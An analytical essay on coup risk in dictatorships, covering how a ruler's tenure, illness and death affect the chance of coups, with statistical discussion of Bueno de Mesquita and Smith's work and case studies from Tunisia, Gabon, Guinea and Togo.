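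These results do not rule out sizable differences. The standard error on the 1.26 estimate implies a range from about 0.90 to 1.76, so coup-installed leaders could be slightly safer than others or in considerably more danger. Zhu also leaves out leaders who lasted fewer than 180 days, which would exclude Za'im and Hinnawi and hide any early peak in risk among rulers like them.

Zhu counts self-coup leaders' time from the date their lawful term should have ended. By then they had usually been in power for years, whereas most coup-installed leaders were new. If long tenure gave strong protection after the first six months, the self-coup leaders should have been clearly safer, but the two ratios are nearly identical. The comparison is only suggestive because a self-coup may provoke opposition that cancels the benefit of experience.

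Regime type mattered more than how a leader came to power. Leaders of military regimes were about three times as likely to be forced out as leaders of dominant-party regimes. Successful coups often create military regimes, so Zhu may have removed part of the effect of coming to power in a coup by holding regime type constant.

In a separate analysis, Zhu found that time in office did not predict self-coups either. This may be because the analysis measured time as total days in office. Zhu suggests that self-coups are rare early in a term and more likely as its end approaches, a pattern that total days would capture poorly.

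### The first months after a coup

A ruler's first weeks after a coup could be safer than the months that follow. Sudduth argues in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* that dictators are more likely to eliminate rivals when the elite's ability to stage a coup is temporarily low. Sudduth's doctoral dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, argues that coups themselves create such periods. A coup changes what each member of the elite expects the others to do, which makes it harder for a while to coordinate against the ruler. This applies to successful coups and to failed ones that leave the old dictator in place.

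The dissertation tests the argument with data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, and reports strong support for it. If new rulers purge soon after a coup because nobody can stop them, those early months are relatively safe for them.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2023) appear to predict the opposite, since they expect purges when the threat of a coup is high. The two accounts may describe different parts of the same decision. A ruler who expects his officers to become dangerous has a motive to purge them, but he can do so safely only while they are disorganised. A new ruler may have both the motive and the opportunity. His risk of a coup is low this month but high over the coming year, so he has good reason to act before the immediate risk rises.

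Purges are only indirect evidence, however, because they show when rulers felt able to act, which is not necessarily when officers were unable to respond. Hinnawi dismissed Abu Assaf about four months into his rule, and the dismissal set off the coup against Hinnawi. Either his period of safety had already ended or he never had one. Za'im also survived his first four months and fell in the fifth. Annual data would record his safe spring and his overthrow in August only as a removal in the first year.

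### When weak leaders fall first

Even if average coup risk declines over ten years in office, individual leaders may be no safer than when they started. The weakest leaders fall first, so the average increasingly reflects the stronger ones who remain. Pooling stable and unstable countries has the same effect, because leaders in unstable countries tend to fall sooner.

In a hypothetical case, two groups of new leaders are each half weak and half strong, and each leader's annual coup risk stays the same while he rules.

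| | Annual risk, weak leaders | Annual risk, strong leaders | Average risk in year 1 | Average risk in year 10 | Year 10 as a share of year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large difference | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 6.5% | 37% |
| Small difference | 10% | 4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 88% |

In the first group, about 4 of every 100 weak leaders are still in power at the start of the tenth year, compared with 63 of every 100 strong ones. The average risk among those still in power has fallen by almost two thirds, although no individual leader's risk has changed. A researcher who fitted a Weibull curve through the first and tenth years would get a shape parameter of about 0.57 and might conclude that experience protects leaders.

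The second group shows that a little variation among leaders can produce a result like the one for irregular removal. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that, for the smallest coalitions, the risk in the tenth year is 82 percent of the risk in the first. A modest difference between weak and strong leaders would produce a figure of 88 percent even if tenure had no effect. If leaders in these regimes differ more than that in ways the model does not measure, the risk to an individual ruler may even rise with time.

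Svolik's model could produce the same averages for the opposite reason. If every leader in the first group started with a risk of 17.5 percent and became steadily more secure, the group's average could also fall to 6.5 percent by the tenth year. Data on when leaders fell would look alike in both cases. The difference matters when assessing a particular ruler, because surviving ten years makes a ruler safer only if each leader's risk falls with time in office. Otherwise, survival is only a sign that the ruler was already strong.

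Differences between countries add to the problem. Zhu notes, citing Powell and Thyne, that more than a third of all coups since 1950 took place in ten countries. Countries with frequent coups change rulers often, so they contribute a disproportionate share of the first-year observations. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's statistical model adjusts for wealth, growth and coalition size, but no model can adjust for what officers have learned about staging coups unless someone has measured it.

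The best remedy would be to compare each leader with himself at different times. This is impossible for successful removals, because each one ends the leader's time in power. Melnick and colleagues could do it for government benefits, which they observe every year. In this comparison, the results for freedom of assembly and torture remained significant, while the others pointed in the same direction but lost significance. The evidence for their mechanism is therefore weaker once differences between leaders are removed, though they describe this test as very demanding because the average leader serves only about four years.

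Coup attempts are more promising to study than removals, because researchers can check whether attempts against the same leader become rarer over time. They would still have to account for what a failed attempt reveals about his strength and the excuse it gives him to purge his rivals.

### Forecasting a rare event

If time in office strongly affected the risk of a coup, it should help forecasters identify leaders in danger. How much it helps depends first on how rare the event is. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2018 analysis includes 186 irregular removals in 7,955 observations, or about 2.3 percent. A forecaster who always predicted no removal would be right almost 98 percent of the time but would miss every case.

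A much better forecast would still raise many false alarms. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of irregular removals and wrongly flags only 10 percent of the other cases. In 1,000 cases at the 2.3 percent rate, it would detect about 18 of 23 removals and give about 98 false warnings. Only 16 percent of the flagged leaders would be removed irregularly.

Tenure adds little to a forecast of irregular removal for the narrowest regimes. On the 2018 estimates, a ruler with a 6 percent risk in his first year would still have a risk of about 5 percent in his tenth. Knowing how he came to power may be more useful. Sudduth and Bell report that including the strength a leader displayed when taking power substantially improved their predictions of how and when he would leave.

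Other warning signs change faster than tenure does. *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a master's project at the London School of Economics, emphasises government revenue, military spending and whether a country is in an IMF programme. It argues that a government in fiscal trouble may be unable to pay its soldiers when it most needs their loyalty. A budget crisis can happen at any point in a ruler's tenure.

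Coup forecasts may also have a limit that better data cannot remove. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2023) predict that coups will be hard to forecast because leaders act to prevent them when the danger is greatest. If a model correctly identifies 100 rulers who each face a 20 percent risk, and half of them remove the threat by buying off or dismissing the plotters, about 10 will fall instead of the expected 20. The forecast will appear to have overstated the risk by a factor of two, although it was accurate before the rulers acted.

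The same problem affects estimates of risk by tenure. New rulers who know they are vulnerable may spend more on supporters and watch their officers more closely than established rulers do. The recorded rate of coups against them would then understate the first-year risk for a ruler who takes no precautions.

### How strong is the case for an early peak?

There is good evidence that a leader's risk of losing power by any means falls with time in office. Bienen and van de Walle found this decline across a large group of leaders. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found it among leaders with small coalitions, who were the most likely to lose power in their first year but also the most likely to be in office after ten years.

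For coups, an early peak is plausible but less certain. Two theories predict it, and Melnick and colleagues say that tests support the version based on selectorate theory. But the 2018 estimate for irregular removals in regimes with the smallest coalitions is close to flat, and weak leaders falling first could explain its small decline. The estimates for somewhat larger coalitions are more compatible with a real fall in coup risk.

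None of these findings shows when in the first year the risk of a coup attempt is highest. Annual data cannot distinguish the first week from the fifth month, and Zhu excludes short-lived leaders, which removes many of the relevant cases. Researchers would need to use monthly counts of coup attempts, separate those attempts from revolts, and compare new rulers who took power in similar ways.

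## Tunisia 1987: illness and the loss of loyalty

Illness can strike at any point in a ruler's tenure and may undo the security he has gained from years in power. Habib Bourguiba led Tunisia to independence from France in 1956, ruled it for 31 years and held the title of president for life. On 7 November 1987 Zine el Abidine Ben Ali, his prime minister for only five weeks, announced that Bourguiba was too ill to govern and took his place. Selectorate theory can explain why a long-established ruler might fall this way, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the explanation with data on when and how leaders died.

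### The night of 6–7 November

Bourguiba was officially 84 and possibly older. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Tunisia Calm as Bourguiba Is Replaced* that his decisions had become erratic. He had recently announced a new ambassador to the United Nations and soon afterwards appointed someone else. On 2 October, according to the paper's first-day report (Los Angeles Times, 1987), Bourguiba had replaced Prime Minister Rachid Sfar with Ben Ali, an army general and the interior minister. As prime minister, Ben Ali was next in line for the presidency, and he kept the interior ministry, which gave him control of the police.

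Accounts from the time suggest two reasons why Ben Ali acted when he did. In September a court had tried 90 Islamists and sentenced seven to death, five in their absence. Bourguiba wanted new trials and more death sentences. The CIA judged in *Tunisia* (1987), a memorandum written nine days after the takeover, that this demand probably explained the timing, because executions would have damaged Tunisia's reputation and provoked more violence. The Christian Science Monitor described a more personal motive in *Relief greets unexpectedly smooth changing of the guard in Tunisia*. Ben Ali had apparently decided not to lead Tunisia's delegation to an Arab summit in Jordan because he feared that Bourguiba would replace him while he was away.

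Troops surrounded the presidential palace near Carthage after midnight. At 6 a.m. a commission of seven doctors chosen by Ben Ali said in a brief statement that Bourguiba's health no longer allowed him to perform his duties. The statement gave no details of his illness. Half an hour later Ben Ali announced the president's removal, and within hours he took the oath of office before parliament. The CIA counted six doctors rather than seven and noted that some were Bourguiba's own physicians.

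Nobody resisted. The security forces detained some people, including Bourguiba's son, but released most within days. Ben Ali kept much of the old cabinet, dropped two of Bourguiba's closest associates, promoted several senior officers and put another army general in charge of the interior ministry.

### A lawful succession or a coup?

In his declaration of 7 November, published as *Tunisia* (Ben Ali, 1987), Ben Ali said he was acting under Article 57 of the constitution, which made the prime minister president if the president died, resigned or became incapacitated. But the constitution did not say who should decide whether a president was incapacitated, so Ben Ali picked the doctors himself, although he stood to gain from their finding.

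Observers described the removal in different terms. The Los Angeles Times called it a "constitutional coup". Its follow-up report was headlined *Tunisians Proud of Painless Coup* but described the removal as in line with the constitution. MERIP's *Authoritarianism and Civil Society in Tunisia* (1997) also calls it a coup, and a French academic chapter, *Tunisie*, uses the term "medical coup d'état".

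The event meets most of Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, since state insiders openly removed the chief executive. Only its illegality is in doubt. The constitution provided for a president's incapacity, and foreign diplomats had noticed Bourguiba's decline. But soldiers surrounded him hours before the doctors issued their finding, so he had no chance to contest it. Because force was used before there was a legal basis for removal, "coup" is the better description, though a reasonable coder could disagree.

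That choice affects the statistics on illness. A coder who accepts Article 57 as grounds for Bourguiba's removal will record his exit as regular rather than irregular. Insiders can remove many healthy rulers early only by breaking the rules, but a ruler's illness gives them a legal pretext. Some removals that depended on soldiers may therefore appear in the data as lawful.

### How illness reduces the incumbent's advantage

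In the loyalty condition from the Syrian case, a leader's advantage depends on his margin, γI − γC, which is how much more likely a supporter is to keep his place under the leader than under a challenger. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add the leader's health to this condition as h, the probability that the leader lives to the next period.

If an established leader lives, he keeps his present supporters. If he dies, a new leader forms his own coalition and keeps each of them with the same probability as a challenger would, γC. A supporter's chance of keeping his place is therefore:

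γI = h + (1 − h) × γC

Subtracting γC from both sides gives the margin:

γI − γC = h × (1 − γC)

The margin is proportional to the leader's chance of survival. If a challenger would keep one supporter in ten, a leader with a 98 percent chance of surviving has a margin of 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 0.88. If that chance falls to 50 percent, the margin falls to 0.45.

The table below uses the same invented values as the Syrian example: a weight on the future of 0.8, a place in the coalition worth 50, and an immediate offer of 60 from the rival.

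| | Healthy leader | Gravely ill leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to the next period | 98% | 50% |
| Margin over the challenger | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Incumbent's advantage | about 35 | 18 |
| Least he must provide now | about 25 | 42 |
| Worst shock he survives if he pays 55 | about −30 | −13 |

The sick leader can still buy loyalty, but it costs him much more. His margin is still larger than the 0.2 of the new Syrian ruler in the earlier example. It would shrink to that level if his chance of survival dropped to about 22 percent.

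A leader's illness can also encourage a revolt, because supporters who expect few future rewards from him have little reason to suppress protests. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, who were both chronically ill when mass movements overthrew them.

The formula assumes that supporters have no better prospects under a lawful successor than under a usurper. If they instead expect a particular heir to keep 80 percent of them, and the leader has only a 50 percent chance of living, each supporter's chance of keeping his place is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and the margin recovers to 0.8. In a later paper, *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith identify this hope of continuity as the basis of support for dynastic rule.

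In Tunisia, Prime Minister Ben Ali removed President Bourguiba, whose office he stood to inherit. Waiting would have spared him the risk of a coup, but he would inherit only if he was still prime minister when Bourguiba died. If in any month Bourguiba had a 2 percent chance of dying and a 10 percent chance of dismissing his prime minister, the chance that death would come first would be 2 in 12, or about 17 percent. A prime minister in this position might well attempt a takeover that was likely to succeed rather than wait. This is one form of the crown prince problem, the danger that a named successor gains both the means and the motive to remove the leader early.

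### Gabon 2019: a sick president survives an attempt

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, suffered a stroke in October 2018 during a visit to Saudi Arabia and went to Morocco to recover. He did not speak to the country until a short recorded address at New Year. Before dawn on 7 January 2019 a small group of soldiers under Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, an officer of the Republican Guard, seized the state radio station in the capital, Libreville. Ondo Obiang said on air that the address had deepened doubts about the president's ability to do his job, and called on the public to rise up. Security forces retook the station within hours, killed two of the soldiers and arrested their leader.

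Both Ben Ali and Ondo Obiang cited the president's poor health to justify their actions, but Ben Ali had far more power. He ran the interior ministry, had a constitutional claim to the presidency and enough support in the army to surround the palace. Ondo Obiang was a junior officer with a handful of men, and his broadcast failed to win over other units.

Bongo's main supporters may also have had less reason to defect. He was 59 and appeared to be recovering, and the Constitutional Court had arranged for the vice-president to chair cabinet meetings in his absence. His supporters could therefore expect him to return or the government to continue much as before. Bourguiba was 84 and senile, so his supporters could not expect him to recover.

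Bongo stayed in power until August 2023, when the commander of the Republican Guard overthrew him just after officials declared him the winner of an election. A dataset of removals would include that coup but omit the 2019 attempt, which had a much clearer link to his illness.

### Using causes of death to infer what insiders knew

A good test of the theory would require a record of what each leader's supporters believed about his health at the time. No such record exists, because leaders hide their illnesses, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith worked backwards from the date and cause of each leader's death.

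They extended the Archigos data to the end of 2016 and looked up the cause of death of every leader who had died within ten years of leaving office. With a combination of web scraping, automated text analysis and reading by hand, they sorted the obituaries into four main groups:

- *Chronic*: a serious long-term illness, such as cancer, that would have been hard to hide from close supporters.
- *Acute*: a serious illness that nobody could have foreseen, such as an infectious disease.
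- *Incident*: an accident, such as a plane crash.
- *Killed*: death by assassination or execution, including deaths during or after an overthrow.

Of the 1,048 deaths, they classed 446 as chronic, 122 as acute, 26 as incidents and 191 as killings. Many of the others were hard to classify because obituaries attributed them to a heart attack (87 deaths) or "natural causes" (111) without enough detail to show whether the leader had been ill for long. A heart attack can follow years of heart disease or kill someone who seemed healthy.

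If a leader died of chronic illness, his inner circle probably saw the death coming, whereas supporters of a leader who died of an infection probably did not. If expectations drive disloyalty, leaders close to death should face more danger when the illness was chronic. To measure how close each leader was to death, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used this formula:

closeness to death = 1 ÷ (1 + years until natural death)

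The score is 1 in the year of death, 1/2 in the year before and 1/6 five years before. It is zero for leaders who lived more than five years longer and for those who were killed or died in accidents.

This scoring works poorly for the two cases in this section. Bourguiba died in 2000, more than twelve years after his removal, so his score for 1987 is zero. Bongo was still alive five years after the 2019 coup attempt, so he too would score zero if the data extended that far. The measure captures fatal illness, but senility or a stroke can alarm a leader's supporters without killing him soon. Counting such leaders as healthy probably makes the estimated effect of illness too small, because the healthy group then includes some sick leaders.

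### Illness and removal by any domestic means

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith first combined all domestic removals, regular and irregular. In the year of a leader's death from chronic illness, his risk of removal was nearly four times that of a healthy leader, and for other natural deaths it was about 2.5 times. Deaths in office did not count as removals, so they do not produce this result by themselves.

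The estimate is 1.305 for chronic illness and 0.970 for other natural deaths on the model's log scale, with standard errors of about 0.3. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but if the estimates are roughly independent, it could easily be due to chance.

Unforeseen deaths also raise the risk by a puzzling amount, since supporters cannot react to an illness they do not expect. Many of the unclear heart attacks and "natural" deaths may actually have followed a long illness. In an appendix, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith moved such deaths into a broader ill-health group if the leader had outlived normal life expectancy. If misclassification explained the puzzle, the risk for leaders still in the unforeseen group should have fallen. Instead, it rose slightly, from about 2.6 to 2.8 times that of a healthy leader. The risk for leaders in ill health was 3.4 times that of a healthy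 leader.

In the appendix, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith still find an overall link between approaching death and removal when they use another measure of political institutions, switch to a different survival model or exclude leaders in their last permitted term. There is less support for the idea that illness matters most in dictatorships, where supporters depend on private rewards. The estimated effect is only slightly weaker in democracies, and the uncertainty about that difference is several times its size.

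### Illness and irregular removal

When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith separated irregular removals from regular ones, they estimated that a leader who would die of chronic illness the next year had about a 70 percent higher risk of irregular removal than a healthy leader. The estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 percent below a healthy leader's risk to about three times that risk, so a large effect is quite possible, but so is no effect.

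Chronic illness and other natural causes of death also have almost identical effects on irregular removal, with estimates of 1.019 and 0.991. The theory predicts a clear difference, because insiders should plot against a leader only if they expect him to die. The estimates are consistent with a general danger near the end of life, but there is no sign that foreseeable illness is more dangerous for leaders than other natural causes.

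The difference is much larger for regular removal, where the figures are 1.067 for chronic illness and 0.055 for other natural deaths. That fits the theory better, but regular removal includes retirements. A leader with cancer may resign because he is too ill to work, even if all his supporters are loyal.

Because irregular removals include revolts, the illness of a ruler like Marcos could also contribute to the estimate without any increase in coups.

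The estimate for irregular removal may be too low, because leaders who died violently count as healthy, and many overthrown leaders died that way. Violent deaths account for 15 percent of leaders with the smallest coalitions but less than 2 percent of those with the largest. If insiders overthrew and executed a dictator with advanced cancer, the data would record a coup against a healthy man. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also report that the effect of chronic illness becomes highly significant when they leave out leaders who had outlived normal life expectancy. Supporters might learn more from illness in a leader of 55 than in one of 85, whose death they already expect. But researchers can divide a sample in many ways, so a result from one subgroup needs confirmation in new data.

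Age has a clearer link to irregular removal than illness does. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measure age relative to Swedish life expectancy at the time, to allow for medical progress. A leader ten years older than another had about a 60 percent higher risk of irregular removal, a highly significant estimate, but only about a 10 percent higher risk of regular removal. A leader's age is hard to hide, so it may be a better guide to what his supporters expected than his later cause of death. The link may also reflect other things, such as impatience among younger rivals.

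### Do sick leaders fall because they govern badly?

Sick leaders might fall because illness makes them worse at governing. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith cite case studies in which Robins and Post found that illness and attempts to hide it led to worse policy. On this account, supporters turn against a leader more because of his decisions than because he may be unable to reward them in the future.

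The two explanations predict different patterns of economic growth. If illness makes leaders less competent, growth should fall as they approach death. Under selectorate theory, growth should hold steady or rise, because a sick leader has to spend more to keep his supporters and may relax political controls to win new ones.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared years within the same country, using about 7,100 annual observations from 166 countries. Growth was about 2.2 percentage points higher in the year a leader died of chronic illness, which implies a rise of about 1.1 points in the year before. The result was similar when they excluded systems with the largest coalitions. Other natural deaths had no significant effect on growth. These results count against the view that chronic illness usually damages the economy.

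These results are weaker evidence that sick leaders bought loyalty, because the study did not measure their spending on supporters in this test. Differences in who stayed in office could also produce the same pattern. Growth protects leaders from removal, so a sick leader is more likely to fall early during a recession. Those still in office near death would then tend to have strong economies, even if none of them had changed policy.

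Growth is also a poor measure of the failings that worried Tunisians in 1987, because Bourguiba's reversals over appointments and his demand for more death sentences would hardly have shown up in that year's economic figures. These actions fit the account of a leader whose judgement had failed, but they also made every official's post less secure, which would weaken loyalty in the way selectorate theory describes. The theory also predicts that sick leaders will relax political controls. Bourguiba did not do so as his health declined, though Ben Ali promised to after replacing him.

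### Separate estimates for coups and revolts

The 2022 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measures coup attempts and revolutions separately instead of using the mixed category of irregular removals. It takes coup attempts from Powell and Thyne's list and identifies revolutions from newspaper accounts. It counts a leader as sick if he dies of a chronic disease within the next five years. The analysis covers about 7,400 annual observations in 162 countries and compares each country with itself at other times, which reduces the problem of pooling stable and unstable countries.

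Bueno de Mesquita and Smith allow the effect of illness to vary with coalition size along a curve. Their coefficients imply these changes in the yearly chance of each event when a leader is sick, in percentage points:

| Coalition size | Coup attempt | Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (smallest) | −9 | −13 |
| 0.25 | +2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +6 | +5 |
| 0.75 | +3 | +1 |
| 1 (largest) | −8 | −13 |

A rise of six percentage points in the middle of the scale is large for an event that happens in only a few percent of country-years. The terms that make the coup estimates peak there are significant at the 1 percent level. This is the best statistical evidence that illness encourages coup attempts, and it applies to regimes between closed dictatorship and full democracy.

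The negative figures at the ends probably result from the curve's shape. Coups almost never happen in systems with the largest coalitions, so illness cannot make them eight points less likely. A quadratic curve that rises in the middle has to bend down on both sides, so the estimates at the ends are unreliable. Illness probably does not protect a ruler with a very small coalition, but this analysis gives no evidence that it endangers him either.

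That fits poorly with the theory's account of loyalty, in which illness should do the most damage where private rewards matter most. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith do have a reason to expect more coups in regimes with medium-sized coalitions, since members of these coalitions receive the least and have the most to gain from a change of system. The 2022 paper also uses a new measure of coalition size, so its middle group differs from the one in the 2018 study. Time in office predicts coups little better here, since none of its terms in the coup model is significant on its own.

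### Why leaders hide illness

The loyalty condition depends on what supporters believe about a leader's health. If he has a 50 percent chance of living but they think it is 98 percent, his margin stays at 0.88 and he can keep paying them the same amount. He has to pay more only once they suspect the truth. This gives leaders a reason to hide illness, so public illnesses such as those of Fidel Castro and Hugo Chávez are exceptions.

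Insiders can still look for signs. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith mention frequent visits to doctors, advanced age and long absences from public view. In an invented example, supporters think at first that one leader in ten is gravely ill. A gravely ill leader has a 60 percent chance of disappearing for a month, and a healthy one has a 5 percent chance. After a month's absence, the probability that he is gravely ill is:

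(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.57

If gravely ill leaders have a 50 percent chance of living and healthy ones 98 percent, supporters put the leader's chance at about 71 percent after his absence. His margin falls from about 0.84 before the absence to 0.64, even though nobody has seen a medical report. A public appearance can restore confidence only if he looks well. Bongo's New Year address gave Ondo Obiang an argument for acting, and Bourguiba's last television appearance convinced at least one long-time foreign resident that he was no longer capable.

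People close to the leader can usually notice these signs and act on them before the public does, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect illness to lead to coups more often than to revolutions. Concealment also makes the effect harder to measure, because a leader who successfully hides a fatal cancer appears in the data as chronically ill even though his supporters had no reason to desert him. The danger to a leader whose illness is known may therefore be greater than the measured average.

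## Guinea 1984 and 2008: coups after a ruler's death

A ruler's illness makes his supporters doubt that he can keep rewarding them. Once he dies, they know he cannot, and they are unsure who will replace him. Ahmed Sékou Touré ruled Guinea, in West Africa, from independence in 1958 until March 1984, and Lansana Conté ruled from then until December 2008. Both died in office of natural causes, and both times soldiers seized power before a permanent successor could take over. In *Guinea's 2008 Military Coup and Relations with the United States*, written for the US Congress, Arieff and Cook (2009) observed that the country had never had a constitutional transfer of power.

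### Eight days in 1984

Touré died on 26 March 1984 during emergency heart surgery in Cleveland, Ohio. His prime minister, Louis Lansana Beavogui, became interim president. Guinea's only legal party, the Democratic Party of Guinea, still had to choose a new leader, who would automatically become president for a seven-year term. Beavogui was the favourite, although the eyewitness account *Grim week in Guinea* reports that people generally expected a relative or close associate of Touré to succeed him.

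Foreign leaders came to the capital, Conakry, for the funeral on 30 March. The soldiers waited until the last of these guests had gone, according to *The Sekou Toure Bubble Bursts!* (1984), a comment in the West African news magazine Talking Drums. Early on 3 April, eight days after Touré's death and hours before the party was due to choose its leader, Conté, then a little-known colonel, led a bloodless army takeover. The soldiers jailed Beavogui and Touré's associates, suspended the constitution and dissolved the party.

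Beavogui held the office lawfully but had little means of defending it. The party had not yet chosen him, and Berliner's *Guinea* describes a harsh struggle over the succession. The regular army had no reason to protect him either. The Christian Science Monitor's *Guinea coup leaders pledge 'genuine democracy' for poor but mineral-rich nation* reported the day after the coup that Touré had distrusted and neglected the army's 10,000 men and relied on a paramilitary force of 9,000. Observers had thought Touré's purges had left no officer able to seize power, and the lack of resistance surprised them.

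The officers said they had acted to prevent another personal dictatorship and a bitter fight between party factions. Berliner accepts that they wanted to avoid a civil war. Their timing also fits a less public-spirited motive, because a day later they might have faced a president with a new seven-year term and a party that had settled its differences.

Conté, like Za'im in Syria, was now a new ruler with powerful allies. His first prime minister, Lieutenant Colonel Diarra Traoré, lost that post in December 1984 and led a failed coup attempt in July 1985. Conté had Traoré executed, along with several of Touré's former associates, and stayed in power for another 23 years.

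### One night in 2008

Conté died at 6:45 p.m. on 22 December 2008 after a long illness. The constitution made the president of the National Assembly, Aboubacar Somparé, interim president and required an election within 60 days. Somparé announced the death on television in the early hours of 23 December and asked the head of the Supreme Court to declare the presidency vacant. The prime minister, Ahmed Tidiane Souaré, and the army chief, General Diarra Camara, stood beside him.

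About six hours later, and roughly half a day after Conté's death, Captain Moussa Dadis Camara announced on state radio that a military council had dissolved the government and suspended the constitution. Souaré insisted that the government was intact, and General Camara said the plotters were a minority of the army. But the general also asked the plotters to wait at least until after the funeral, which suggests that he could not stop them.

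The plotters had not settled who would lead them. Soldiers at the main army camp in Conakry first chose a lieutenant colonel, Sékouba Konaté, but some objected that the post should go to someone more senior. The council's leaders discussed three candidates late on 23 December and named Captain Dadis Camara the next day. On 25 December Souaré and nearly all his ministers surrendered at the camp, where Souaré addressed Dadis Camara as "President". Within days the council retired 22 senior officers, including General Camara.

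Somparé had a constitutional claim to the presidency and the support of the army's most senior general, but junior and mid-level officers staged the coup, and the generals evidently could not command enough troops to stop it. Overdue legislative elections also weakened his claim. Although Dadis Camara had just suspended the constitution, he argued that Somparé was no longer a legitimate successor because his mandate as assembly president had expired.

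Datasets may record these two coups differently. In 1984 soldiers removed a sitting interim president, Beavogui, which fits Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup. In 2008, as in Chad in 2021, the lawful successor had not yet taken office. A list of how leaders lost power would show two natural deaths, and it would include the 1984 coup only if it counted Beavogui's eight days in office. Arieff and Cook leave him out when they count three presidents between 1958 and 2009.

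### Togo 2005: breaking the law to keep the regime

Gnassingbé Eyadéma, who had ruled Togo since 1967, died on 5 February 2005. As in Guinea, the president of the National Assembly was next in line, but he was abroad and could not get home. The army ignored the constitution and installed Eyadéma's son, Faure Gnassingbé. Parliament then made Faure president of the Assembly so that the succession would look lawful. Foreign pressure forced him to step down later that month, but he won an election in April.

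Eyadéma had prepared for his son to succeed him. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, cites news reports from 2003 that he had made his son a minister and that within weeks the press was asking whether he had found his successor.

| | Guinea 1984 | Guinea 2008 | Togo 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful successor | Prime minister as interim president, until the party chose a leader | President of the National Assembly | President of the National Assembly |
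| Who took power | Colonel Conté | Captain Dadis Camara | Faure Gnassingbé, with the army's support |
| Time since the ruler's death | 8 days | About half a day | Same day |
| Effect on the old regime | Ended it | Ended it | Kept it in power |

After the president's death in Guinea, soldiers removed the people around him. Soldiers in Togo instead kept the dead president's circle in power through an illegal succession, which a researcher could reasonably count as a coup but not as the collapse of a regime. Anyone making a claim about what follows a dictator's death therefore has to specify whether they mean a coup or the collapse of a regime.

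### How often a coup follows a death

In most dictatorships, the ruler's death changes little. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) conclude in *When Dictators Die* that natural deaths in office, unlike most changes of leader, rarely create an opening for regime change. Their summary in Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, covers all 79 autocratic leaders who died naturally in office between 1946 and 2012.

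| Outcome | After a natural death in office | After any other exit |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

A regime here means the group in power and its rules for governing, so it can survive a change of leader. Sharman (2024), in *Autocratic Succession and Access to Foreign Finance*, cites the 2016 paper for a 25 percent chance that an autocracy collapses after its ruler dies, but gives no time window. That is close to the paper's five-year figure of 24 percent. Only 13 percent of the regimes had collapsed by the year after the death. The chance of a coup, a separate measure, was 6 percent in the year of the death.

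The comparison with other exits makes a ruler's death look safer than it is, because those exits include removals by coup, each of which automatically counts as a coup in the year the leader left. A better comparison would be a year in which a similar dictatorship kept the same ruler throughout. Without that baseline, the 6 percent figure does not show whether a ruler's death raises or lowers the risk of a coup.

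In the regime figures, the danger appears to be concentrated soon after a ruler's death. Of every 100 regimes, 13 had collapsed by the following year and another 11 collapsed over the next four years, a rate of only about 3 percent a year among those that survived the first period. The gap between the two periods may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because "the following year" could extend to nearly two years after the death.

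Coups may be even more concentrated soon after a death. Six percent of 79 deaths is about five coups, which should include the two in Guinea. Even if those were the only two that came within two weeks, a coup followed 2.5 percent of deaths that quickly. A country with a coup risk of 5 percent a year would have a risk of about 0.2 percent in any two weeks. On these figures, a coup is more than ten times as likely in the two weeks after a dictator's death as in an ordinary two weeks, although nearly all regimes survive that period. But both coups happened in one country, so the true ratio could be much lower.

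Annual data can also fail to link a coup to the death that preceded it. Conté died nine days before the end of 2008, so if the officers had waited until January, a count of coups in the year of his death would have missed theirs.

An earlier article by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, which the website Madan republished as *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, gives the same 6 percent for coups but a higher regime survival rate, 92 percent, over an unspecified period. Its examples include Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Monarchies usually have established ways to choose a successor, so an average that includes them will understate the risk in a country like Guinea.

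Some features of Guinea did make trouble more likely. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 22 percent of highly personalised dictatorships, which lack a strong party or military, collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6 percent of more institutionalised ones. Recent protests or coups also increased the risk, and in an earlier article they link the unrest after Conté's death to previous instability. In 2007 his forces had fired on protesters, killing at least 30.

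In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) treat that crackdown as evidence that Guinea's elite agreed on using force to keep Conté in power. If so, the agreement did not extend to his successor, since the same elite lost power within a day of his death. Touré's Guinea is harder for them to explain, because its ruling party had a monopoly on politics, which should have made the regime one of the safer ones. A party may offer little protection in the days before it has agreed on a leader.

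### Why insiders usually close ranks

Dictators who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that such a ruler leaves behind people who chose to support him rather than challenge him, and who would risk their own privileges by fighting over the succession. Part of the stability after a death may therefore come from the kind of regime that keeps a ruler in power for so long.

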